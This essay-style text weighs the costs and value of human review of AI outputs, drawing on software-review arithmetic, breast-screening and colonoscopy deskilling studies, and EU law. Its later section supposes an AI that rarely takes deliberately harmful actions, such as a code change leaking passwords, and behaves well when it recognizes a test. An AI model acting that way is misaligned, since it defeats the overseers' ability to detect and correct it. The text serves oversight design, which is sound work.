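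Suppose a software team's AI writes 1,000 changes a month, and an AI reviewer finds more faults than the human reviewers in a separate test. The human reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change at $100 an hour, which costs $25,000 a month. Their overrides fix 12 ordinary faults a month and introduce seven, a net reduction of five. At $2,000 per fault, the overrides save $10,000, so the human review seems to lose $15,000 a month.

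But over the past year, the people caught three serious faults that the AI reviewer had missed, each of which would have cost $100,000. If they continue at that rate, they save another $25,000 a month, and the review is worth $10,000 a month more than it costs. However, three faults is a small sample, and the latest version of the AI reviewer may catch such faults itself.

The team could also have people review only the 200 changes a month that affect payments or logins. Suppose these contain 90% of the serious faults and 20% of the ordinary ones. The table shows each option's monthly value compared with no human review.

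| Option | If people still catch three serious faults a year | If the AI now catches them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review all 1,000 changes | +$10,000 | −$15,000 |
| Review the riskiest 200 | +$19,500 | −$3,000 |
| Review none | $0 | $0 |

If the team could only review everything or nothing, it should stop reviewing once it is 40% sure that the AI now catches the serious faults (10,000 / 25,000). But in both columns, reviewing the riskiest 200 is better than reviewing everything, so the team should give up human review only if it is about 87% sure (19,500 / 22,500).

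These figures assume that both mistakes last equally long. The mistake of stopping too early may last longer, because nobody is left to find the faults the AI misses. If it does, the team should multiply each monthly cost by the number of months it expects that mistake to last.

### Choosing what people should do

Keeping human review everywhere makes sense while it is still worth the effort, or while the evidence is limited and a mistake would be serious. The curl project, for example, has kept human review even though bots often find problems that its reviewers missed.

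When people help with only some cases, the team can send them just those. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations favored giving most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction. Choosing which cases to send people is hard. They should get the cases the AI is unsure about and a random sample of the rest, because the AI may be confident but wrong on some of those.

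A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening tested a less drastic change, in which fewer radiologists read each mammogram but a person still read every one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. The trial therefore mostly compared one radiologist using AI with two working without it.

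| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes earlier results showing that the AI had reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

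The higher sensitivity may matter less than it appears to. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. Over the following two years, there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference of only 11. Some of the other extra cancers found with AI might have appeared later, so finding them early could still save lives, but others might never have caused harm.

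The trial is good evidence that a screening program can drop the second reader for many women without missing more cancers. It isn't evidence for dropping both readers, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. It also can't show whether the benefit came from the AI's marks or from giving the riskiest mammograms to two readers.

It also shows how long r can be. The interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last women joined in December 2022. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the AI as Transpara version 1.7.0, so a hospital with a newer version can't assume the same results. Much of the delay was unavoidable, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. But the researchers published the workload results in 2023, and other teams can also report quick measures first.

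People can also move to tasks where they still improve the results. In the scans of curl, the AI found real faults but often exaggerated their severity, so a similar project might have people rank the reports by severity instead of searching for more faults. The team should test people in this new role too.

If a team removes the review, it should still have people check a random sample, in case an update makes the AI worse. With a small sample, they could take many months to notice. For example, if they check 50 of 1,000 outputs a month and an update raises the AI's error rate from 2% to 4%, they will see an average of two errors a month instead of one. Rerunning the saved test cases after each update is much quicker.

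### How the choice affects later tests

Overseers who stop practicing may lose skill, which would widen the AI's lead in a later test even if the AI had not improved. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it on only on some days.

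In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, on the days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

There are several reasons to doubt that the AI caused it:

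- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the extra work could explain the drop. Poland had suspended its screening program, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists.
- The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that Osmani also doubts they could lose real skill in three months.
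- The centers that had found the most adenomas before the AI arrived had the largest drops. If their earlier results were partly luck, a fall was likely anyway.

The doctors may also have kept their skills but paid less attention on days without the AI. An overseer test would show a lower score in either case, but a lapse in attention is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards.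 Neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant.

The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, though a smaller loss is possible. But Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while their doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues waited until theirs had stopped, so any loss might be temporary. Most overseers are like the Polish doctors because they keep using the AI between tests.

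A team that first measures its people after adopting an AI may overestimate both how much the AI helps and how far it is ahead. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they ever used the AI. In the months after it arrived, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies without it and 25.3% with it, so the AI seems to help only when compared with the later baseline.

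Testing people before they start using the AI, and later on equally hard cases, shows whether their own skill has declined. If the AI's lead has grown from three points to nine because the AI gained two and the overseers lost four, practice might reverse much of that growth. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots practice flying without autopilot. Practice takes time and is only worthwhile if the team still needs the skill.

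Sending people only some cases also distorts later tests. If they now see only the hardest tenth, their accuracy will fall and their override rate will probably rise, even if they haven't changed. The team should keep testing them and the AI on a random sample of all cases, or at least compare results only within the same kind of case.

### Reasons for human review other than accuracy

The law may require human oversight even when the AI outscores its overseers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and to disregard or override the systems' output. It also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't generally require a person to check every output, so a company may be able to review less while keeping the power to intervene.

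*The oversight paradox* points out that a law can guarantee a person the chance to intervene, but not the ability to tell when to do so. It proposes that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the AI, not just the presence of a reviewer. An override audit or a test with planted errors could demonstrate that ability. The article also discusses the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. A token review doesn't satisfy that law, because the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the knowledge to assess it. A company whose reviewers can no longer find the AI's mistakes might therefore also have a legal problem.

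Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved. Somebody who loses a job or a loan because of an AI may reasonably want a person to explain the decision, answer for it and correct it if it is wrong. An appeals process may meet this need better than a quick human review of every case, because reviewers can spend more time on disputed decisions.

People may also be needed to guard against misbehavior, which accuracy tests can easily miss. If an AI takes a deliberately harmful action once in 100,000 cases, a test of 500 cases has about a 0.5% chance of including one. An AI might also behave well whenever it recognizes a test.

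A reviewer who should no longer overrule the AI on ordinary faults can still guard against misbehavior. For example, they could stop a software change that sends customers' passwords to an unknown address and ask for a second opinion. The team should test this ability by planting misbehavior, because a reviewer who can't recognize it provides little protection.

How managers treat mistakes also matters. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that doctors may find it safer to agree with an AI than to risk having to defend a wrong override. If managers ask for an explanation of every override but never of an approval, reviewers have a reason to approve everything. Managers could instead ask reviewers to explain a random sample of both, and treat a careless approval as seriously as a careless override.
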